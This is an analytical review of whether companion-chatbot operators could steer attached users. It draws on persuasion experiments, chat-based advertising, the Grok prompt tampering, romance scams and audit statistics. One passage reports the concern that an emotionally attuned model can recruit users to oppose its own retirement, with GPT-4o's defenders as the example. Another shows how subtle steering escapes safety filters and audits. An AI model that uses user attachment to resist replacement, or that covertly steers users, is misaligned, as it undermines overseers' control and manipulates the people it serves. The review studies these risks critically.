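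Complaints have worked when they came quickly from paying customers, though the number of customers who might leave seems to matter more than how loudly they protest. Replika partly reversed its decision in seven weeks. In August 2025, OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* predicted that a product with 700 million weekly users would change more slowly from then on, because users hate change. The protests of February 2026 were larger but failed. By then OpenAI had given two weeks' notice, had newer models with adjustable warmth, and had few users left on the old model.

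Revolts also depend on users noticing a change and disliking it. In OpenAI's small trials of the flattering update, users seemed to like it, which is largely why the company released it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. Users are more likely to revolt when a companion turns cold overnight than when it becomes more agreeable or mentions a travel service in one chat out of fifty. The known revolts are therefore weak evidence about whether users would resist deliberate steering, which an operator would presumably try to make pleasant.

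Leaving a companion is easier than leaving a social network, because the user doesn't need to bring friends along. Zvi expects plenty of fairly good rivals to exist, but he also sees a risk that a history of interactions will lock people in, especially if that history becomes part of the model instead of a list of memories they can copy. The GPT-4o campaign suggests many attached users don't regard rivals as substitutes. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. This figure may exaggerate their loyalty, since people who had happily switched had little reason to keep posting.

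An operator has no power over a companion that runs on the user's own computer, as Lange accepts, provided the user controls the model and its settings. Running one takes some skill and good hardware, and the model has to be available, which is why GPT-4o's admirers want its weights. Copying a companion's memories is often not enough. After Chinese platforms removed companions in July 2026, some users exported chat logs of over a million characters to programs on their own machines, while others refused because they felt the result would no longer be the same partner.

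Operators also have imperfect control over what their companions say. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. An operator that can accidentally make a model flatter hundreds of millions of people might also fail when it tries to steer them on purpose. But an operator wouldn't need to control every reply to have leverage over users. It would only need to shift the average, and Kirk and colleagues raised and lowered a model's average warmth quite reliably.

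### Who else could hold it

An operator's power over users passes to whoever takes control of the company, for instance by buying it, and users who chose the old owner have no say. Many companion apps also depend on another company's model, and that supplier can force changes on them. For example, OpenAI scheduled the oldest version of GPT-4o that it offers to outside developers for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

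Governments can use this power without owning the services. Italy's order concerned only Italians' data, but Replika responded by changing companions everywhere. A larger case is China, where national rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid services from inducing emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners to minors. The Chinese magazine article *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 冷杉RECORD, 2026) reports that at least two large platforms shut down the humanlike companions that users had made that day, including those of adults. A woman in Shandong was telling her companion to wait for her to come home when she got an error message that it had been deleted. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes another woman who cried for days.

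The Chinese government's stated aim was to protect people from dependence, and these reactions arguably show that the dependence was real. Still, a state that can remove companions could also require them to avoid certain subjects or praise certain policies, which would be harder to notice. An intruder who gained access to a system prompt could do the same until someone noticed. An intruder who stole the chat logs couldn't control the companion but could blackmail its users.

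The AI system itself might also gain power over attached users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Something like this happened with GPT-4o. Users campaigned to save it while a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called it "an insufficiently aligned model." The way OpenAI trained the model is enough to explain this, without any plot by the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked, users became attached to the result, and some of them defended it. Such defenders would help a model that aimed to avoid replacement, but nothing in the #keep4o studies suggests that GPT-4o tried to recruit them, and OpenAI retired it anyway.

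## Do users act on what a companion tells them?

People often do what a chatbot suggests, at least when the request is small and they can act on it right after the conversation. In experiments, chatbots have persuaded people to sign petitions, give to charity and choose a promoted book. But the participants hardly knew the chatbots, so the results can't show whether attachment to a companion makes people easier to influence.

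### From agreeing to acting

Suppose Juno urges Dev to sign a petition for cheaper train fares. Dev might find the argument convincing but forget it by morning, support the campaign a little more, tell Juno that he will sign, or actually sign. The leverage argument depends on users acting, but most experiments measure only opinions. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of chatbot avatars that encourage sustainable habits, warns that persuasive effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable.

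### How far chatbots change opinions

The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. In conversations averaging nine minutes, the models argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. People then rated their agreement with the position 9.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 than a control group did, averaged over the conditions tested. Someone who would otherwise have rated their agreement at 40 would rate it at about 49, still slightly against the position. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

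Of the ways models argued, giving facts, or claims that sounded like facts, persuaded people most. Telling a model to give plenty of information raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values did less. But the information instruction also reduced accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

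Training also made the models more persuasive. Like Chai, the team used a reward model to choose among drafted replies, but theirs predicted changes in opinion instead of engagement. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and much less to that of commercial ones. An operator that already chooses replies this way could optimize them for persuasion by training its reward model to predict changes in opinion.

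Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. The models were given each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also given details such as age and party. Juno has much more information about Dev after two months. The result is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can work out how to sway someone from a few demographic facts, but it doesn't test what a companion could do with a long record of what a user has confided.

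Most of the change in opinion fades. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. When 2,782 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

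Those human persuaders included world debating champions and professional canvassers, and the chatbots beat every group. The chatbots seem to have won mainly by writing more. A typical chatbot reply was 294 words long and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, though both still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. A companion that sends short, chatty messages would therefore lose some of its advantage but could still be as persuasive as a very good human debater.

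### Moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the moral judgments of 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

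The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts it had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 before the discussion to 7.0 right after and 6.8 at follow-up. For the 26 people with acts it had tried to condemn, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the neutral group of acts barely changed.

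These shifts are sizeable, but they could have another explanation. Very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in that direction. The neutral acts couldn't reveal this drift because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but the test would have been stronger if the chatbot had also pushed some high ratings higher.

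The claim that the effect grew over two weeks is also weak, because the ratings immediately after the discussion and at follow-up did not differ significantly. The change also did not carry over reliably to how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. An overall effect on punishment appeared right after the conversations but was gone two weeks later, although people whom the chatbot had urged to be stricter did want more punishment at follow-up. So the experiment shows that a chatbot can probably shift how people rate particular acts for two weeks, but not that it can change their values.

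Participants said the two chatbots were about equally likeable and convincing, but only one changed people's ratings. So people can find a chatbot convincing without changing their minds. Teng and colleagues take the similar scores to mean that people were unaware of the influence, but a person can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like them.

### Following personal advice

Advice is closer than political argument to what people seek from a companion. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population and had them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with their health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, when the researchers asked whether they had followed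 the chatbot's advice.

Among those who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. More than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. A language model rated the stakes by how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the advice was. When the chatbot had personal details about the user, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't.

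In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies, which makes the 75.6% less striking. Some people may have said yes to please the researchers, and nobody checked what they had done. Much of the advice may also have been easy to accept because people already meant to do something similar. Someone who asks how to sleep better and is told to put the phone away at eleven has probably considered it before. People who said after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report doing so, but that doesn't show how many would have acted without the advice.

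Following the advice also didn't make people better off than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being right after the conversation, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who said they had followed advice reported better well-being than those who hadn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so motivated people may have done more and felt better.

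The main limitation for the leverage argument is that the chatbot's advice was meant to help the user. A user who follows advice about his own problem is getting the help he wanted, and he might react very differently if the same chatbot asked him to do something for its operator.

### Petitions, donations and books

Some experiments measure whether people do what a persuader asks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive campaign updates. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared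 with chats about a neutral topic.

Of the eight strategies a model used to win support for a petition, packing the conversation with facts was among the best at increasing support but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

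The paper also reports no correlation (0.05) between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and instructions, but with so few data points the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5. The difference between strategies is better evidence that persuading people and getting them to act require different methods. It also suggests that an operator would find it easier to get a user to act on wishes he already has than to give him new ones. Juno might struggle to make Dev care about Lisbon, but if he already wants to go, helping him choose a date could be enough.

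Chatbots have also raised money. In the experiment with canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the chatbot raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants faced a new choice about donating, neither effect was detectable. Participants were giving away money the researchers had just given them, which is easier than giving away their own.

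For shopping, the best evidence comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They let 2,012 regular readers choose an ebook to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books afterwards, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

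| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

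Showing a product first made little difference, but having the chatbot argue for it nearly tripled the share of people who chose it. This suggests that an operator may gain more by having a companion recommend a product than by quietly selecting which products it mentions, though showing a book first is a weaker form of selection than leaving out its rivals. Concealing the persuasion made it much harder to detect but reduced the chatbot's success by a third.

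The choice of book mattered little to most participants. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the book, more than 60% in every group took the dollar. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book, so the chatbot influenced which book they picked but not how much they valued it. About five percentage points fewer kept their book after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. Users of a companion might react more strongly to such a discovery because they had trusted the companion.

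### Five days of conversation

Most of these results come from studies of a single conversation, but a companion may talk to the same person every night. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither.

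In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. They also became more receptive to its advice, by 0.08 points a session on the study's scale. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert, and more likely to think it acceptable to seek friendship from one. Every group used a chatbot and the topic changed each day, so some of these trends could reflect the order of the topics or practice with the questions.

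Personalisation had smaller and less consistent effects. It didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot. After the first session, both personalised groups were 0.3 to 0.4 points less receptive to advice than the group without personalisation. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, only instructions on how to personalise its replies. Those instructions may therefore have lowered receptiveness, rather than discomfort with a stranger who knows too much. The questionnaire group caught up somewhat during the week. People in the memory group seem to have disclosed more facts about themselves over the sessions, though they didn't report being more open.

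On the last day, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. Participants had to list alternative uses for a household item with the chatbot's help, and believed that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. Some of the chatbot's suggestions were impossible, and people with a personalised chatbot accepted about as many of these as people without one. The memory group did accept more of the plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison and didn't correct it for the number of tests they ran. Nobody did the task before the first session, so it also doesn't show whether five days of use made people rely on the chatbot too much.

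### Does warmth or attachment make people comply?

If attachment gives operators leverage, a chatbot should be more persuasive when it is warmer, or at least when people have come to trust it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested warmth directly. The researchers asked 407 British adults whether a fictional city should adopt a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Some people got a warm version that praised their questions and used emojis, and others got a neutral one. The study also varied whether the assistant explained its points with analogies from the person's job or hobbies.

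The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or analogies alone weakened this effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale, but adding both left it roughly unchanged. The assistant's style had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

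Participants were quite willing to follow a chatbot over experts, and making the chatbot friendlier didn't make them more willing. But a few emojis don't create much rapport, and praise can seem like a sales tactic when someone is judging a budget. The month-long British trial of warmer and colder chatbots varied their manner far more thoroughly. Its participants said they relied more on the warm ones, but the trial didn't test whether they would do what those chatbots asked.

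*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, came closer to testing what happens after a relationship has formed. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with a person and a language model, believing both were human. They trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the person's. This is the most worrying result about rapport, but the sample was very small and the participants didn't know they were talking to a machine. The study also compared a model with a human, so it can't show how much of the compliance came from trust.

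In the experiments on goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues, emotional appeals kept people in the chat for longer, but these people had known the companion for only 15 minutes. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) studied a longer relationship. Over a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day that had hidden goals for each conversation, such as going deeper into a subject or moving on to a new one. Some felt pushed, and learning about the goals afterwards made some feel more in control and others disenchanted. The researchers interviewed participants about who seemed to be steering the conversation, but did not measure whether Day could change what they did outside it.

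None of these studies tested whether people who already had a long-term companion would act on its requests. The fourth premise of the leverage argument, that attached users act on what their companions say, therefore rests on evidence about other people. Long-term users might be more compliant, because they trust the companion and don't want to disappoint it. But they might also notice sooner when it starts to sound like an advertisement.

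Attachment could matter even if it makes no single message more persuasive. According to the papers on both sets of political experiments, the obstacle outside the laboratory is getting people to sit through a conversation with a persuasive chatbot without paying them. A companion's users already talk to it by choice. Its operator could also repeat a message before the effect of the last one faded, though nobody knows whether repetition would build up the effect or make users tired of the message.

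### How a small effect could add up

This illustration uses invented figures except where it names a source. Suppose an operator has 20 million monthly users, about as many as Character.AI has had, and instructs its companions to ask a quarter of them to donate to a charity. The number of extra donors is the number of users, times the share who receive the request, times the change it makes in the share who donate. If that change is one percentage point, the result is

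$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.01 = 50{,}000$$

For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the canvassing firm in the donation experiment recruited 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The donors gave about £36 each on average. The operator would match that number of donors if its request raised the share who gave by only 0.45 percentage points.

| Change in the share who act | Where the figure comes from | Extra people |
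|---|---|---|
| 19.7 points | Petition signing in a paid experiment | 985,000 |
| 1 point | Invented | 50,000 |
| 0.1 points | Invented | 5,000 |
| 0.01 points | Invented | 500 |

The change in behaviour is by far the least certain input. The operator knows how many users it has and decides how many receive the request, but there is little evidence from the experiments on how many would act. The 19.7-point figure comes from people whom researchers paid to have the conversation, and signing a petition cost them nothing. Fewer people would surely agree to give £36 of their own money, and the table shows that the total could fall from hundreds of thousands to hundreds.

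On a larger service, even the smallest change in the table would affect many people. Teng and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, and Luettgau and colleagues cite estimates that up to 20% of people who use such chatbots regularly ask for personal advice. If that share applies to ChatGPT, that is up to 180 million people, and a change of 0.01 percentage points among them would affect up to 18,000.

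An election is harder to influence because only users who can vote in the right place count. Suppose a candidate leads by 10,000 votes in a region where 200,000 voters use the same companion. Each voter who switches from the leader to the opponent narrows the margin by two votes, so the operator would have to switch 5,000 of those users, or 2.5%, to produce a tie. A nine-point shift on an opinion scale may not change a person's vote.

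An operator could measure the missing number, which is how much a companion's request changes what users do. It would send a request to a random sample of users and compare them with the rest, the same kind of comparison Chai and Meta used to test engagement. Outside researchers can't run this experiment without the operator's cooperation.

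## Have operators or others used chatbots to steer people?

Operators already target advertisements based on what people tell chatbots. In May 2025, a change to one assistant's instructions made it push a political conspiracy theory. Criminals use chatbots to help win their victims' trust. There is much less evidence that any operator has deliberately used people's attachment to a companion chatbot to change what they buy, believe or vote for.

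The table sorts the main claims. A claim is documented if a company's own statement, a court filing or published research supports it, alleged if it is an accusation that no court has confirmed, and hypothetical if it describes something that could happen.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Meta uses people's chats with its AI to choose advertisements | Documented |
| OpenAI chooses advertisements from the current ChatGPT conversation | Documented |
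| The buyer of Character.AI could use its chat records without limits | Alleged |
| Advertisers' money changes what a companion recommends | Hypothetical |
| A changed prompt made Grok push a conspiracy theory | Documented |
| A state uses companions to spread propaganda | Hypothetical |
| Romance scammers use ChatGPT to write to victims | Documented |
| Chatbots run whole romance scams without human help | Hypothetical |

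### Selling to people who are attached

Getting a user to spend money would be the most direct kind of commercial steering by a companion. The nearest documented case is the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who had to pay to win back her AI boyfriend. Her account doesn't show that the operator designed the couple's arguments to make her pay, or that the same thing happens to many users.

Companion apps also make money from advertising. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from a sworn declaration by Character.AI's chief executive in the company's bankruptcy. The company began showing advertisements in mid-2025, and its monthly income from them rose from about $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026. That was nearly half of its $5.3 million revenue for the month, and subscriptions made up the rest. According to the declaration,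 the service has about 12 million monthly users, fewer than the 20 million that outside trackers had estimated, and active users spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it.

Advertising therefore earned about 21 cents per user per month. If users really averaged two hours a day, that would be about a third of a cent per hour of conversation. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and Rijo puts computing at 45% of its costs. If that share applied in August, computing alone cost about $6 million, more than the company's revenue. Longer chats may bring in more advertising money, but at these rates they can still lose money overall.

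These advertisements came from outside networks, not from characters recommending products. But an operator that earns so little from ordinary advertisements has a reason to try something more persuasive. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with ebooks, arguing for a product worked far better than just showing it first.

### From private chats to targeted advertising

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. In its example, someone who chats about hiking then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Instagram's privacy policy changed to match on the same date, according to Naidu (2025) in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*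 reports that users can adjust their advertising preferences but can't opt out of the practice. At launch, the policy excluded the European Union, the UK and South Korea because of their privacy laws, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta to sell targeted ads based on this*.

Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people advertisements. The list doesn't mention loneliness, break-ups or money troubles, which people often discuss with a companion. The promise also covers only advertisements, while the policy covers recommended posts and videos too. If a user told a character on Instagram that his sister had cancelled again, nothing on the list would clearly stop Meta from using that to show him advertisements for weekend breaks.

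A Meta privacy manager told reporters that people already assumed their chats fed into advertising, but a critic quoted by Fortune (2025) said chatbots give people an "illusion of privacy" while they hand their data to a company. Both could be right about different users. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, has asked the Federal Trade Commission to suspend Meta's practice of using chats for advertising. EPIC points out that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but didn't disclose this use of chats until October 2025, although the company is under an order not to misrepresent how private users' information is. Meta's alleged violation of that order has not been proven.

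OpenAI shows advertisements in ChatGPT on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. The system picks them based on the topic of the current conversation, not past chats or memories (Pogorelec, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, 2026). In August 2026, the company extended the ads to 31 European markets (GadgetBond, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in 31 European markets*, 2026). In October, OpenAI introduced a more visual ad format and put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

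Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers and shows the sponsored result. Leaving out memories protects people with a long history on ChatGPT, but it protects them less when they spend an hour describing a divorce, because the current conversation already contains what an advertiser would want to know.

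In these systems, the chat influences the advertisement, but steering in a stronger sense would require the advertiser to influence the chat. *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (The Media Online, 2026) reports researchers' warning that this could happen. Some products are moving closer to this. *Meta Tests Shopping Recommendations In Chatbot Browser* (MediaPost) reports that Meta has tested a feature for some American users that responds with a row of products, prices and links and briefly explains its recommendations. A useful shopping assistant would do the same, so the feature is not evidence that payment changes the advice. But users can recognise a labelled advertisement beside an answer more easily than a commercial preference within the answer.

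### Does a friendly persona hide the company?

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff described a business model in which companies collect data about people's behaviour, predict what they will do and sell advertisers the chance to reach them at the right moment. With enough data and control of the screen, she argued, a company can also shape the behaviour it predicts. Olof-Ors and Smit (2025), in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, apply this to humanlike chatbots. They think a persona helps the company in four ways:

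- People who feel they are in a relationship disclose more intimate things.
- They come back more often and for more purposes, which produces more data.
- They see a friend instead of a corporation, so they overlook the company's part in influencing them.
- They resist regulation, because a rule that changes the product feels like an attack on someone they know.

Tests of Character.AI give the third point some support. The Consumer Federation of America found that all five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters it tested told a researcher that their conversation was confidential. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) quotes one reply from the group's testing: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The operator stored the chats anyway. When Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked characters on the same service in November 2026 whether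 they were human, two said yes, including one playing Oscar Wilde. A character that stays in its role will naturally claim to be human, and most users probably know it isn't. A false promise of confidentiality is more serious, because a user who knows he is talking to software could still believe it.

The fourth point is only partly right. Olof-Ors and Smit cite as evidence the furious reaction of Replika's users after a regulator intervened. But many of those users also blamed the company, and the campaigners for GPT-4o directed their demands at OpenAI. A persona may hide the operator during ordinary use, but users notice the operator when it changes something they love.

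Olof-Ors and Smit also claim, without demonstrating it, that companies intend these effects. Their account fits businesses funded by advertising better than those funded by subscriptions, since an app that charges monthly fees can profit from attachment without selling predictions to anyone. Olof-Ors and Smit accept that chatbots could widen access to tutoring and health advice, and that relationships with chatbots might be as fulfilling as human ones.

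The pending sale of Character.AI raises the practical question of who is behind the persona. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have opposed the sale of its chat records (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The sale as first proposed covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The chats came with internet addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to some users. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was one day old when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and the company later disclosed that a New York investment firm backs it.

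The attorneys general allege that the deal wouldn't limit what the buyer does with the data, and that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete chats. The company denies that it is selling to a data buyer, and says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer is committed to its privacy standards. The final terms exclude minors' accounts. The Consumer Federation of America fears misuse by advertisers or data brokers, which is still hypothetical. But the new owner would receive both the records of what users confided and control of the characters they confided in, so it could use the data without selling it.

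### Grok and "white genocide"

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. Kuhn notes in *Artificial empathy* that Elon Musk, whose company xAI runs Grok, had promoted the same conspiracy theory. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic, and that this broke company policy. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor the chatbot around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible.

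The claims and the changed prompt are documented, but the motive is not. Musk's own views aren't evidence that he ordered the change.

The episode is the clearest evidence for one premise of the leverage argument, that an operator can change what a chatbot says to everyone at once. Someone edited the prompt, without retraining the model. xAI said the company hadn't approved the change, so any employee with access to a chatbot's prompt may be able to steer it.

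Grok was acting as an assistant, though, mostly answering strangers in public, so users had no companion bond with it that could be exploited. There is also no evidence from the episode that anyone came to believe the theory. The replies were so irrelevant to the questions that users quickly noticed and compared them. A companion that mentioned the same theory only to users who had already complained about immigration, in private and in a sympathetic tone, would have been much harder to catch. xAI has since added companions to Grok, but that doesn't show it has used them politically.

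### Could states use companions for propaganda?

Ilan Manor, who writes about digital diplomacy, thinks companions could become a new means of spreading disinformation. He observes in *AI Companions* (Manor, 2025) that language models already reflect their countries of origin. He says that European models, when asked why America supports Ukraine, emphasise its commitment to NATO, while Chinese models emphasise its ambition to dominate. People who trust a companion with their private lives may also come to trust what it says about world events.

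E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* makes nearly the same case and gives hypothetical examples. A Russian-made companion could offer mental health support while gently presenting the war in Ukraine as a defence against NATO. A Chinese one could soothe a user's anxieties and introduce "diverse" views on Taiwan. Such an app would cost little to build because it could run on an existing model. Journalists and fact-checkers couldn't rebut its claims because they wouldn't see them, and someone whose companion had helped him through a divorce might refuse to believe that it was spreading propaganda.

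These examples are all hypothetical. Neither essay names an operation that has used a companion, and Manor wrote in December 2025 that this use "has yet to take form". Italy and China have openly forced operators to restrict or remove companions, but that differs from using companions to persuade people.

The essays explain persuasively why such an operation would be hard to counter, but are less convincing about whether it would work. Their examples of national bias show that models give different answers, but not that those answers changed anyone's mind. Building an app may be cheap, but a foreign agency would also have to attract users, keep them for months despite commercial rivals, and then move the conversation from personal matters such as a break-up to political ones such as the Donbas without annoying them. Taking over or pressuring an operator that already has millions of attached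 users seems more practical. It would also need fewer people to cooperate than a conventional propaganda campaign, since one prompt can replace many writers.

### Romance scams

Romance scams are the strongest evidence that an emotional bond can lead people to do something very costly. In the scams Gressel and colleagues studied, the scammer befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks or months, then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The researchers cite an estimate that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years, but that figure doesn't measure losses to romance scams or chatbots.

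Between 2022 and 2025, the team interviewed 145 people from inside these operations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and build trust with them. The 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards all reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a suggested reply, had the chatbot translate their own messages into languages they didn't speak, or had it make a rough draft sound like an "upper-class professional".

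None of the insiders described a chatbot that ran a whole scam alone. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model, and the gangs left the final request for money to their most skilled people. Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable as model prices fall. Their forecast is plausible because most of the work consists of scripted text messages.

In their week-long experiment, about ten people complied with a hidden language model's request, compared with about four who complied with a human's. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the numbers are small and the request was only to install a harmless app. The model also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game, which could explain some of the difference. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not professional scammers. Still, the model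 clearly held participants' attention better. They sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

Even the real scams don't show how much attachment alone influences people. Scammers look for people who have money, are lonely and aren't suspicious, and drop those who seem unpromising. The remaining victims also expect to get rich. They see fake profits and can often withdraw a little real money at first, which would reassure an investor even without any attachment to the scammer. A high success rate among people chosen this way is weak evidence of what the average companion user would do.

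An operator's users generally know that they are talking to software, and it wants them to keep paying for years, whereas a scammer takes what he can and disappears. It also has a reputation, assets and customers to lose. But it doesn't have to search for lonely people or spend weeks gaining their trust, because its users have already come to it and told it about themselves. Scams suggest that people may agree to large requests from someone they are attached to, but an operator would usually do better from many small ones. It has less reason for restraint if it is about to run out of money and has little reputation left to protect.

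### Would anyone notice?

Most of the documented cases became known because a company announced what it was doing or made an obvious mistake. Steering by omission or tone would leave much less evidence, because any single reply may look reasonable. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used safety filters on romance-scam conversations. The filters flagged none of the conversations, because messages that befriend someone look harmless.

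The number of conversations that an outside auditor would have to compare rises steeply as the steering gets subtler. Suppose a companion normally mentions a certain travel company in a share $p_1$ of chats, and the operator secretly raises this to $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual threshold for significance, the auditor would need roughly this many conversations from before the change and as many again from after it:

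$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of conversations where a chatbot mentions something would take about 2,300 conversations in each group being compared, which a determined research team could collect with test accounts. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 in each group. Yet if 12 million users had one chat a day, that smaller rise would produce 12,000 extra mentions daily.

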